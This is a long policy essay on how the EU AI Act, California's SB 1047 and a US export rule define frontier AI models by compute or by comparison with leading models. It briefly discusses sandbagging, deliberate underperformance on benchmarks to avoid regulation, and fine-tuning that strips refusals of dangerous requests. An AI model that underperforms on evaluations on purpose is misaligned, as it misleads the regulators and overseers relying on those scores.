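Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has such capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act doesn't name the baseline models or specify a margin or time lag for the comparison. It also leaves the metric open, requiring only "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The word "recorded" suggests that somebody must have measured the baseline models, so a model that a laboratory keeps to itself arguably doesn't count, though no court has ruled on this.

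Few companies could apply that definition to their own products, so Article 51 adds a fixed threshold. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The presumption and the definition can give different results for the same model, so there are four possible cases.

| Training compute | Matches the most advanced models | Falls short of them |
|---|---|---|
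| Above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Covered unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| 10^25 FLOP or less | Covered, but the provider may not have to notify anyone | Not covered unless the Commission designates it |

The top right cell probably contains many models, since about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025 and they can't all have been among the most advanced. The bottom left cell is more worrying for a regulator. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came close to the frontier with less than half of 10^25 FLOP.

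*Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model acquiring high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. Read literally, that includes a model like R1 if it matched the leading models. But a footnote in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) narrows the duty. Until the Commission adopts benchmarks, only the compute threshold or a large modification of a covered model triggers a notification. The Commission would have to identify capable models below the threshold by itself.

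The Commission must also amend the thresholds when necessary for them to "reflect the state of the art". It would do this by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the member states, either of which can block it. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but does not specify whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the growing compute of the leading models is a reason to raise it. The case for raising it seems better because the Act defines the class by comparison with the leaders, although the presumption would then no longer cover models that were frightening two years earlier.

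### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. *Annex XIII*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the kinds of input and output. It also lists benchmark results (including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use), the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered users. The Act presumes a high market impact if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

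A model's reach does not depend on how advanced it is. A mediocre model that half of Europe's banks rely on could qualify, because a fault in it would spread widely. Annex XIII therefore lets the Commission cover models that the comparison would miss, but only one model at a time.

The Act's application to specialised models is disputed. It covers only general-purpose models, which can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for including ESM3, a protein-generating model, but describes that wording as ambiguous for biology. A recital on systemic risk, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, mentions lower barriers to developing biological and chemical weapons, so the legislators had more than chatbots in mind. But the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model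 is more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, so ESM3 would have to qualify as an exception. Even then, comparing it with the most advanced general-purpose models would be awkward, because it would outperform them at designing proteins but fail nearly every test used to rank them.

### How a provider could rebut the presumption

Suppose that in late July 2026 a fictional company, Norda, plans a language model that will take 3×10^25 FLOP to train. It expects the model to be good but well behind the leading models, and it would like to avoid the Act's heavier duties.

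Norda has to act before it starts training. The Commission reasons that a company allocates its compute in advance and can therefore estimate the total before the main run. Once Norda knows the run will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must give its estimate to two significant figures, explain how it calculated the number, and submit its arguments against classification with the notification.

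The law allows such arguments only "exceptionally", and Norda bears the burden of proof. Norda can use benchmark scores to argue that its model will not have high-impact capabilities. At this stage the scores can only be forecasts, based for example on the results of smaller models. The Commission strongly advises adding anything else that affects capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training methods, the expected use of tools and how much text the model can take in.

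The comparison is with the most advanced models "at the time of notification", which the European Commission does not name. The Commission says the required level of capability will rise over time. It will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Norda's compute of 3×10^25 helps its case because it is only three times the threshold and about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

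The strength of that case depends on which models the Commission includes in the baseline. If Norda forecasts a score of 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its model is more than 14 points behind Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time. If "most advanced" means the seven models within about four points of the top, Norda's model clearly falls short. If it means every model at least as good as the best one from a year earlier, OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, Norda's model matches the baseline and stays covered. Both readings fit the wording of Article 3(64).

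The date of comparison puts Norda at a disadvantage. If Norda needs nine months to train and release its model, and the leading models keep gaining about a point a month, its model will be some 23 points behind at release. The Commission, however, will have compared a forecast for Norda's model with the leading models in July. The evidence is also weak that early, because people may understand a model's full capabilities better after its release, according to Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*.

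Norda could instead concede that its model will match the leaders but argue that it still won't be dangerous. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) defends this approach, arguing that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for systemic risk. Otherwise, a leading model with near-perfect guardrails would count as risky when it wasn't. The Commission agrees that such exceptions may exist but rejects this example. It will not exclude a model because of existing or planned safeguards, since someone must keep checking that they work. That is sensible, because people have often got around safeguards, but it leaves few arguments for a provider whose model is among the best.

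The Commission decides whether the arguments are substantiated enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If it intends to refuse, it must send Norda a draft of the decision, give it access to the file and hear its reply. Norda's duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs Norda. Norda must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for instance if the finished model does much better than forecast, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can still designate the model under Annex XIII.

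The procedure has no obvious way to remove a model from the class once later models overtake it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52 gives no such right to a provider whose model entered the class through the presumption, because that provider presents its arguments with the notification. In a July 2025 statement on a website about the EU AI Act, the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice on safety named o3 among the most advanced models on the EU market. A year later, o3 was about 15 points behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. If the Commission applies the article as written, the baseline for new models changes, but a model already in the class stays there.

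### Firms that modify someone else's model

The pause letter did not specify which version of GPT-4 it referred to. For models in general, the Commission counts a model from the start of its main training run and treats everything the same company does to it afterwards as part of the same model. A company that fine-tunes its own model for two years therefore still has one model, though it must keep adding up the compute.

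When another firm modifies a model, the guidelines compare the modification with a single baseline, the original model. The firm becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities too.

The ratio has a simple meaning. With the approximation $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, a modification that trains all the parameters on $D'$ further tokens gives

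$$\frac{C_{\text{mod}}}{C_{\text{orig}}} \approx \frac{6ND'}{6ND} = \frac{D'}{D}.$$

The test is roughly whether the firm trained the model on a third as much text as the original developer did. The Commission chose a ratio to treat large and small models alike.

 According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, firms will cross this line only in exceptional circumstances, so most fine-tuning brings no new obligations.

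A firm that cannot know or estimate the original's compute has to use a fixed number instead. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. If the original took 5×10^26 FLOP, a firm that knows this can use up to 1.7×10^26 FLOP on modifications, fifty times as much as a firm that doesn't. A developer that keeps its compute secret therefore increases the legal risk for others who build on its model.

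Small modifications can also add up. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and a second firm adds 2.9×10^24, or 32% of the original. The total is now 1.19×10^25, above the threshold, but the developer stayed below that threshold and the second firm stayed below the one-third limit for modifiers. If five firms in turn each add just under a third of the compute in the version they received, the total reaches $(4/3)^5$, or about 4.2 times the original. If each adds just under a third of the first model's compute instead, the total is still about 2.7 times the original. The Commission's section on modifiers does not explain how to treat such a series.

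The one-third threshold is only indicative. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and a firm can do that with little compute, for example by training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring the change in behaviour by comparing the two versions' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. This is closer to the Commission's test, but a firm can do it only after making the modification.

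### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its chapter on safety and security lightens some measures for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk. A model can serve as the reference if:

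- it was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the Commission's AI Office has received the report;
- the company knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards;
- the company has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three further conditions:

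- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- It scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, beyond a negligible error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards could foreseeably increase the risk.

The company must leave a safety margin for whatever it is unsure of. The reference model will usually be one of its own because, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies rarely know enough about other companies' models. A model that qualifies does not need independent outside evaluators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company also does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report.

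The benchmark condition reverses the dominance test, because the new model must not outperform the reference model on any benchmark. New flagship models will seldom pass, so the provision should mostly help smaller and cheaper versions of a model the company has already assessed, which seems reasonable.

A separate clause of the Code exempts a model from the security commitment, which is meant to prevent theft of the weights, if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. If Epoch AI's index were the metric, the release of Kimi K3's weights would have exempted GPT-5, which scores seven points lower.

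### How small differences accumulate

The allowance for "minor" gains matters if a company can compare each new model with the one before it. Suppose the company treats a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index as minor and releases ten successors to an assessed model that scores 140. The table uses the index's formula to predict each model's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Model | Index | Predicted benchmark score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the assessed model |
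|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed model | 140 | 24% | – | – |
| Successor 1 | 141 | 28% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Successor 5 | 145 | 48% | 5 points | 24 points |
| Successor 10 | 150 | 72% | 4 points | 48 points |

On a benchmark of 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so each step could be mistaken for noise. But the tenth model answers three times as many questions as the first. If the assessed model scores $m_0$ and a company's new model may score up to $\varepsilon$ above the model it is compared with, model $n$ can reach $m_0 + n\varepsilon$ when each model is compared with its predecessor, but only $m_0 + \varepsilon$ when each is compared with the assessed model.

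The Code makes long chains of comparisons harder by requiring a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment. This may not prevent them, because a successor that skipped only the outside evaluation might still count as fully assessed and could then become the reference for the next model. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring every reference model to have been tested by outsiders.

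### Chains of medical devices

American regulators have dealt with such chains since 1976, when companies became able to sell many kinds of medical device without directly proving them safe and effective. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can instead show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Once cleared, the new device can be a predicate itself.

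*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain for the ASR XL, an artificial hip that the FDA had cleared without a clinical trial. The chain went back more than five decades and through 95 devices. The manufacturer, DePuy, recalled the hip in 2010 because too many patients needed it replaced. *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse* (Heneghan and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that the clearances of 61 mesh implants ultimately rested on two products, one of which its manufacturer had withdrawn in 1999.

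Researchers chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases don't show how often chains fail. In a broader study, *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been subject to the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to suffer such a recall themselves. Part of that difference may be because some types of device are riskier than others, whatever their predicates. The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that clearance by equivalence does not establish that a device is safe or effective. Nobody had systematically assessed the devices on the market in 1976, so equivalence to them could not show that later devices were safe or effective. The Code creates a smaller problem of the same kind by accepting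 models released before July 2025 as references.

The FDA judges equivalence before a device goes on sale, whereas under the Code the company judges it and the AI Office may check. A mistaken clearance can put a dangerous device on the market, while a mistaken claim under the Code removes outside testing and publication but leaves the company's own assessment in place. If a reference model loses its status, the Code gives the company six months to find another or apply the full measures, whereas a manufacturer's voluntary recall does not by itself stop others from using the device as a predicate. Except for letting the company judge equivalence, the Code is stricter in these respects. But a chain of hip implants took fifty years to reach 95 devices, and AI companies release new versions every few months, so a chain of AI models could grow much faster.

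### Practice up to December 2026

No provider is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption or tried to, and the public record contains no contested classification or designation. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish notifications or its decisions on them. Article 52 requires it to publish only an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. If a provider successfully rebutted the presumption, its model would not be on the list, and outsiders could easily assume that the provider had never notified the Commission about it.

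The AI Office has begun enforcing the Act. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties, so the Office already treats some companies as providers of such models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The Office has few people for technical disputes. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement started, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

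The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's package of amendments to the Act, the Digital Omnibus. The Commission has not announced a revised version of its 2025 guidelines.

The most developed alternative to compute comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which released six studies by outside experts in October 2025 (European Commission, 2025). In one of them, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine benchmark scores into a weighted sum and compare it with the sum for a reference model $r$. A model $x$ has high-impact capabilities if

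$$\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x) \ge \sum_i w_i\, s_i(r).$$

The weights come from a principal component analysis of the scores of more than 30 models. The worked example uses four benchmarks, on general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A model that does badly on individual benchmarks is ruled out without being tested on the rest, which saves effort. An expert group would help to update the benchmarks, the threshold and the reference model every six months. Between updates, the definition would be a named-model definition, so a company could look up the baseline and test its own model against it, which Norda could not do.

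Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example reference and left the actual choice of model to the enforcement authority. GPT-4o was 17 months old when the study came out, and OpenAI had already released GPT-5. A threshold set at GPT-4o would therefore have covered many models that were no longer among the most advanced. Choosing the reference model is both a technical decision and a decision about how many companies to regulate.

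A benchmark rule would also give companies near the threshold a reason to seek low scores, when they normally want high ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore include measures against deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, and suggest that some benchmarks might be private. They concede that researchers have not fully shown what the combined score means. The Commission has not adopted their method, and compute remains the only numerical test in Article 51.

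## American attempts to write a comparison into law, 2024 and 2025

The EU compares each new model with the leading models of the time, whereas California came close to adopting a comparison with a hypothetical model from 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers of "covered models" would have had to secure the weights, be able to shut the model down, and write a safety protocol before they began training.

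The version of the bill that the California Senate passed in May 2024 had two alternative tests. The first was training compute above 10^26 operations, the number in President Biden's executive order. The second covered a model whose developer used so much computing power that "it could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) worded this second test the same way. Performance was to be judged by the benchmarks commonly used to measure the general performance of state-of-the-art models.

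### A baseline that nobody had trained

The year fixes the baseline permanently, so a developer in 2030 would still have compared its model with what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the words "in 2024" had also remained in the first paragraph of the definition by mistake, and Wiener had agreed to remove them. By mid-April that paragraph contained only the compute test, and the year appeared only in the performance test. If the year had stayed in both, a company could have argued that the compute test applied only to models trained in 2024.

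No public model had passed 10^26 operations when the Senate voted, so a developer would have had to extrapolate from smaller models to estimate how well the baseline performed. The clause also refers to "an" AI model trained on that much compute, which could mean a good one or a bad one. Grok 3, the first model estimated to have passed 10^26, scored about the same as the far cheaper DeepSeek-R1. If Grok 3 is a fair example of a model trained with that much compute, the baseline is fairly low. The drafters probably meant a competent training run, though they didn't specify one.

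On a close reading, the clause covers a model if its developer used enough compute that good performance was to be expected, regardless of how well the model actually performs. This matters for unusually efficient models such as R1. Before R1 came out, few people would have expected so little compute to produce a model that good, so the clause might not have covered it. The clause would have covered a later model built with the same methods and compute, because its developer would have had every reason to expect the same result.

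The bill fixed every part of the comparison except the benchmarks. The tests "commonly used" for leading models change every year or two, so a developer in 2027 would have had to estimate how a hypothetical 2024 model would have scored on tests written after 2024. Statistical methods like the Epoch Capabilities Index can link old tests to new ones, but the bill did not mention any of them.

All of this had to happen before training, because the duties began then. The developer would have made the forecast, and the state's attorney general could have disputed it in court afterwards.

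### A way out for weaker models

The May version contained a second comparison, used to exempt models. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if its model would score lower than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a model not covered by the bill that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or one that already had an exemption. This resembles the baseline of models known to be safe that Anderljung and colleagues considered in 2023.

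Because a new model had to be weaker than its reference on every benchmark, each model in a chain of exemptions would have been weaker than the last, whereas the EU's Code of Practice permitted small gains that could accumulate. But the condition was hard to meet, even for a weaker model. If such a model has a 90% chance of scoring below its reference on each of ten benchmarks, and the results are independent, it has only a 35% chance of scoring below on all ten. A developer also had to predict these results and certify the basis for its claim under penalty of perjury. The bill excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

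### The case for the clause and the objections

The argument for the performance clause was that algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 was capable enough to need precautions, an equally capable model in 2027 would need them too, even though training it might take only a tenth of the compute.

Ten industry groups objected to the wording in a letter of 8 May, published by the software trade association SIIA (2024). They complained that there was "little to no certainty" about what the clause would mean in practice, that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and that small malicious models could be more dangerous than large ones. The complaint about obsolescence is sound for the fixed number, but the performance clause was meant to deal with it. The complaint about uncertainty is stronger.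 The bill provided for a new state office to issue guidance on the thresholds, but only by July 2026, some eighteen months after the law would have taken effect.

MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports a second concern, that the clause would catch smaller models as time went on. It certainly would have, because by the summer of 2026 many companies could build a model that matched the best of 2024, even though such a model was well behind the leaders. Supporters could reply that a model does not become less dangerous when others overtake it. That reply is convincing only if the model's ability was dangerous to begin with, which nobody knew in 2024. The limited duty exemption was supposed to release the models that turned out to be harmless.

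### From a widening test to a narrowing one

In June 2024 Wiener replaced the performance clause with a minimum computing cost. A covered model now had to require both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. "We're not looking to cover startups," he explained, as quoted in Transformer's *Wiener*.

The change from "or" to "and" reversed the direction in which the law would move. Let $C$ be a model's training compute, $t$ the number of months since the end of 2024, $h$ the halving time for algorithmic progress, and $p(t)$ the price of one operation in dollars. The May version covered a model, roughly, if

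$$C > 10^{26} \quad \text{or} \quad C \times 2^{t/h} \ge 10^{26}.$$

The later version covered it if

$$C > 10^{26} \quad \text{and} \quad C \times p(t) > 10^{8}.$$

The May threshold falls as algorithms improve, while the later threshold rises as computing gets cheaper, because $100 million buys more operations. The table uses the earlier estimate of eight months for $h$, a rough starting price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, and an illustrative assumption that this price halves every thirty months.

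| Date | Least compute covered, May version | Least compute covered, with the cost floor |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1.0×10^26 | 1.4×10^26 |
| End of 2025 | 3.5×10^25 | 1.9×10^26 |
| End of 2026 | 1.3×10^25 | 2.5×10^26 |
| End of 2027 | 4.4×10^24 | 3.3×10^26 |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than seventy. With a halving time of 14 months instead of eight, the May threshold at the end of 2027 would be 1.7×10^25. The table leaves out the bill's inflation adjustment to the $100 million, but neither that adjustment nor the longer halving time would change which threshold is higher.

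The $70 million figure comes from the blogger Zvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, which cites a back-of-envelope estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Zvi also cites $110 million as the cost on older chips. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* instead put the cost of such a run above $100 million at the time. If so, the floor excluded nobody at first. Its account of the change is the same in substance. Between the May version and the final text, the drafters went from worrying that the law would come to cover too little to worrying that it would cover too much.

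Zvi, who supported the bill, thought the practical loss might be small, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and anyone well behind them could have claimed an exemption anyway. This is a fair point about the leaders, but it does not apply to an efficient follower, which the May version might have covered and the later one could not.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) observed that a threshold of 10^26 operations could prove too high if a model trained on 10^25 became capable of catastrophe, or too low if models trained on 10^26 turned out to be harmless. To restore some flexibility, it proposed letting a state agency change the compute threshold from 2027. But the agency could not have changed the cost floor, so models that cost less than that to train would have stayed outside the bill, however dangerous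 they were. The committee also removed the limited duty exemption, which left the bill with no comparison between models.

The committee acknowledged another weakness. The bill made a firm that fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the result only if the firm used at least 3×10^25 operations. But according to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on some 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI has said that about 200,000 tokens of fine-tuning, one 65-millionth of that amount, are enough to begin changing a model's behaviour.

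The California Legislature passed the bill on 28 and 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to thresholds based on cost and computation. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law about the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". The deleted clause would have met part of this objection by covering smaller models with equal general ability, but it would have missed specialised ones. Newsom also wanted a law to consider whether a system was used in risky settings, which a comparison between models cannot do.

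### Is "similar" too vague for a law?

US courts can strike down a law as unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. The best evidence on how they treat definitions based on comparison comes from drug law.

In the 1980s, chemists were slightly altering banned drugs to make legal substitutes. Congress responded in 1986 with the Federal Analogue Act, which treats an unlisted substance as a banned drug if it is intended for human consumption and resembles a drug on the two strictest federal lists. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to the listed drug's. Its effect on the nervous system must also be "substantially similar to or greater than" the listed drug's, or the seller must claim or intend that it is. Most appeals courts require a substance to meet both tests. The wording of the effect test closely resembles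 California's "similar or greater performance", and the structure test plays a role a little like that of compute.

Defendants have argued for decades that the Act is too vague, usually without success. One succeeded in *United States v. Forbes* (1992), when a federal court in Colorado refused to apply the Act to a stimulant called AET because chemists had disagreed about whether its structure was similar enough. Later courts gave such disagreements less weight. In *United States v. Klecker* (2003), an appeals court compared diagrams of two molecules and found that the Act gave fair warning. Another appeals court rejected a similar challenge in *United States v. Requena* (2020). In practice, each side calls chemists and a jury decides, so two juries can reach different verdicts about the same substance.

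The Supreme Court considered the Act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold stimulants labelled as bath salts to a video store in Virginia. The trial judge had not required the jury to find that he knew what made them illegal. The Court held that prosecutors must prove knowledge in one of two ways. They can show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know which substance it was, or that he knew the specific substance and the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know that the law treated it as one. The Court did not need to rule on whether "substantially similar" was too vague, but it remarked that requiring knowledge reduces such concerns.

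A few months later a federal appeals court applied this strictly in *United States v. Makkar*. The trial judge had let the jury infer that if two shopkeepers knew their incense had an effect similar to a banned drug's, they also knew it had a similar structure. The appeals court overturned the convictions because substances with similar effects can have quite different structures. Likewise, AI models with similar performance can use quite different amounts of compute, as R1 and Grok 3 did.

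Judging by these cases, a court would probably not have struck down California's clause just because it used the word "similar". Judges have accepted the word in a law that carries prison sentences. They allow more vagueness in civil laws that regulate businesses, and SB 1047 relied mostly on civil penalties.

However, the drug cases differ from California's 2024 proposal in two ways. First, a chemist can compare the structures of the listed drug and the suspected analogue, but nobody could have examined California's baseline, and the new model would not have existed either when the duties began. Second, a dealer who copies a banned drug usually knows which drug he is copying, whereas a developer could have broken the law through an honest mistake in forecasting, because the performance clause depended only on what "could reasonably be expected". The industry groups' complaint is therefore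 better as a prediction of expensive disputes than as a constitutional argument.

Drug regulators can also add a substance to the list once it becomes common, after which nobody has to argue about similarity. SB 1047 offered only a weak version of this remedy. For fentanyl, Congress went further in 2025 and permanently banned a whole class of related substances. The law replaced a vague comparison with a precise one by defining the class through specific changes to the molecule.

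An agency that tried to make a clause like California's precise could face a different legal problem, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to federal agencies when a law is ambiguous. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of electric motors. In 2011 a court let the Department of Energy count motors of up to three horsepower as "small" because the law was unclear and the department's reading was reasonable. Today the court would decide for itself what "small" means. If Congress copied the May version of SB 1047 without clearly authorising an agency to translate it into a compute figure each year, developers could challenge every update.

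### The rule that let open models set the baseline

The federal government tried its own comparison in January 2025. The Biden administration, in its last week, published the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Most of the framework concerned chips, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also describes a new control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. According to the law firm Steptoe, this would have been the first export control on model weights in American law.

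The control applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, a company would have needed a licence to export them to any country. BIS would normally have approved exports to a list of close allies and refused the rest. The rule exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model.

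If $o$ is the most powerful open-weight model at the time and $m$ measures power, the rule therefore controlled a closed model $x$ if

$$C(x) > 10^{26} \quad \text{and} \quad m(x) \ge m(o).$$

The security exemption in the EU's Code of Practice rests on the same reasoning, which export law had long recognised as "foreign availability". The baseline also cannot fall, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

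Which models a strong open release would have exempted depends on how one measures power. When BIS published the rule, the largest open-weight model by compute was probably Meta's Llama 3.1, at about 3.8×10^25 operations. By that metric the exemption covered nothing, since every model above 10^26 was also above the best open one. Five days later DeepSeek released the weights of R1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, R1 scored 0.6 points higher than Grok 3, so by that metric Grok 3 would have been exempt when it came out the next month. That gap is well within the measurement error, so chance would in effect have decided whether Grok 3 was controlled.

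If the rule had still been in force in July 2026, when the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 157.3, it would have lifted controls on any of OpenAI's closed models GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that had passed the 10^26 threshold. GPT-5.5, at 158.7, would have stayed controlled. The standard version of GPT-5.4 scores 156.5, below Kimi K3, but its Pro version scores 158.6. If the two share the same weights, as seems likely, whether an exporter needed a licence would have depended on how long the tester let the model run before answering.

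An exemption based on overall power can also cover a model that is better than the open one at something dangerous. A closed model might score two points below Kimi K3 overall and still be better at hacking. A competitor can also learn a developer's methods from a model's weights, which matters even if the model is unremarkable.

The rule set a separate limit for models built on top of an open one. These stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5×10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. The second figure was higher only if that model took more than 10^26 operations to train. If someone had published an open-weight model trained with 3×10^26 operations, the limit for everyone building on open models would have tripled to 7.5×10^25.

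Cloud companies would have had to follow all this too. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* lists as a warning sign any request to help certain foreign-owned customers train a model whose weights the rule controls. A cloud company would have had to guess during training how good the best open model would be when training finished.

The framework was never tested, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and that BIS would not enforce it. The administration argued that the framework would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries, reasons that have little to do with how the exemption worked. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, noted that BIS had only begun the rescission and had given no date for the formal notice or for a replacement.

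### When ordinary computers became supercomputers

BIS had some reason to want a threshold that rose automatically. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In early 1994 the Clinton administration raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. The next year it sorted countries into four tiers with separate limits. The table shows the speed above which civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, needed an individual licence.

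| Announced | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years. It stayed the same for almost four years, then went up five times in thirty months. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, by showing it surrounded by tanks, because the export rules treated it as a possible weapon. Congress slowed the process further by requiring a 180-day review, later shortened to 60 days, before any new threshold for sellers to notify the government could take effect.

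Machines were getting faster, and buyers could also link many ordinary computers together to get the performance of a large one, which a limit on single machines could not prevent. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the metric eventually became obsolete and that the controls were ineffective at best for several years. BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure in 2006.

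An exemption tied to what anyone could buy would have spared the government most of these revisions. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, criticised officials for basing the increases on what the market was selling without properly assessing what a foreign military could do with the faster machines. The same criticism applies to automatic increases, because a computer's wide availability shows that it is hard to control, but not that it is harmless.

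AI thresholds go out of date faster. At the recent pace of fivefold growth a year, the training compute of the leading models rises 27-fold in about two years.

### The laws that passed

The states that did legislate defined the models they cover by a fixed compute threshold. Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three are in force or enacted. They mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* finds the same threshold in all three laws, 10^26 operations, which a 2026 federal draft would repeat.

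SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the 10^26 threshold by splitting up the work. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test limits the number of companies affected even if hundreds of models pass the threshold, which is roughly what a frontier-relative baseline would do. The test is crude, though, because a small company with an excellent model has lighter duties than a large company with a mediocre one.

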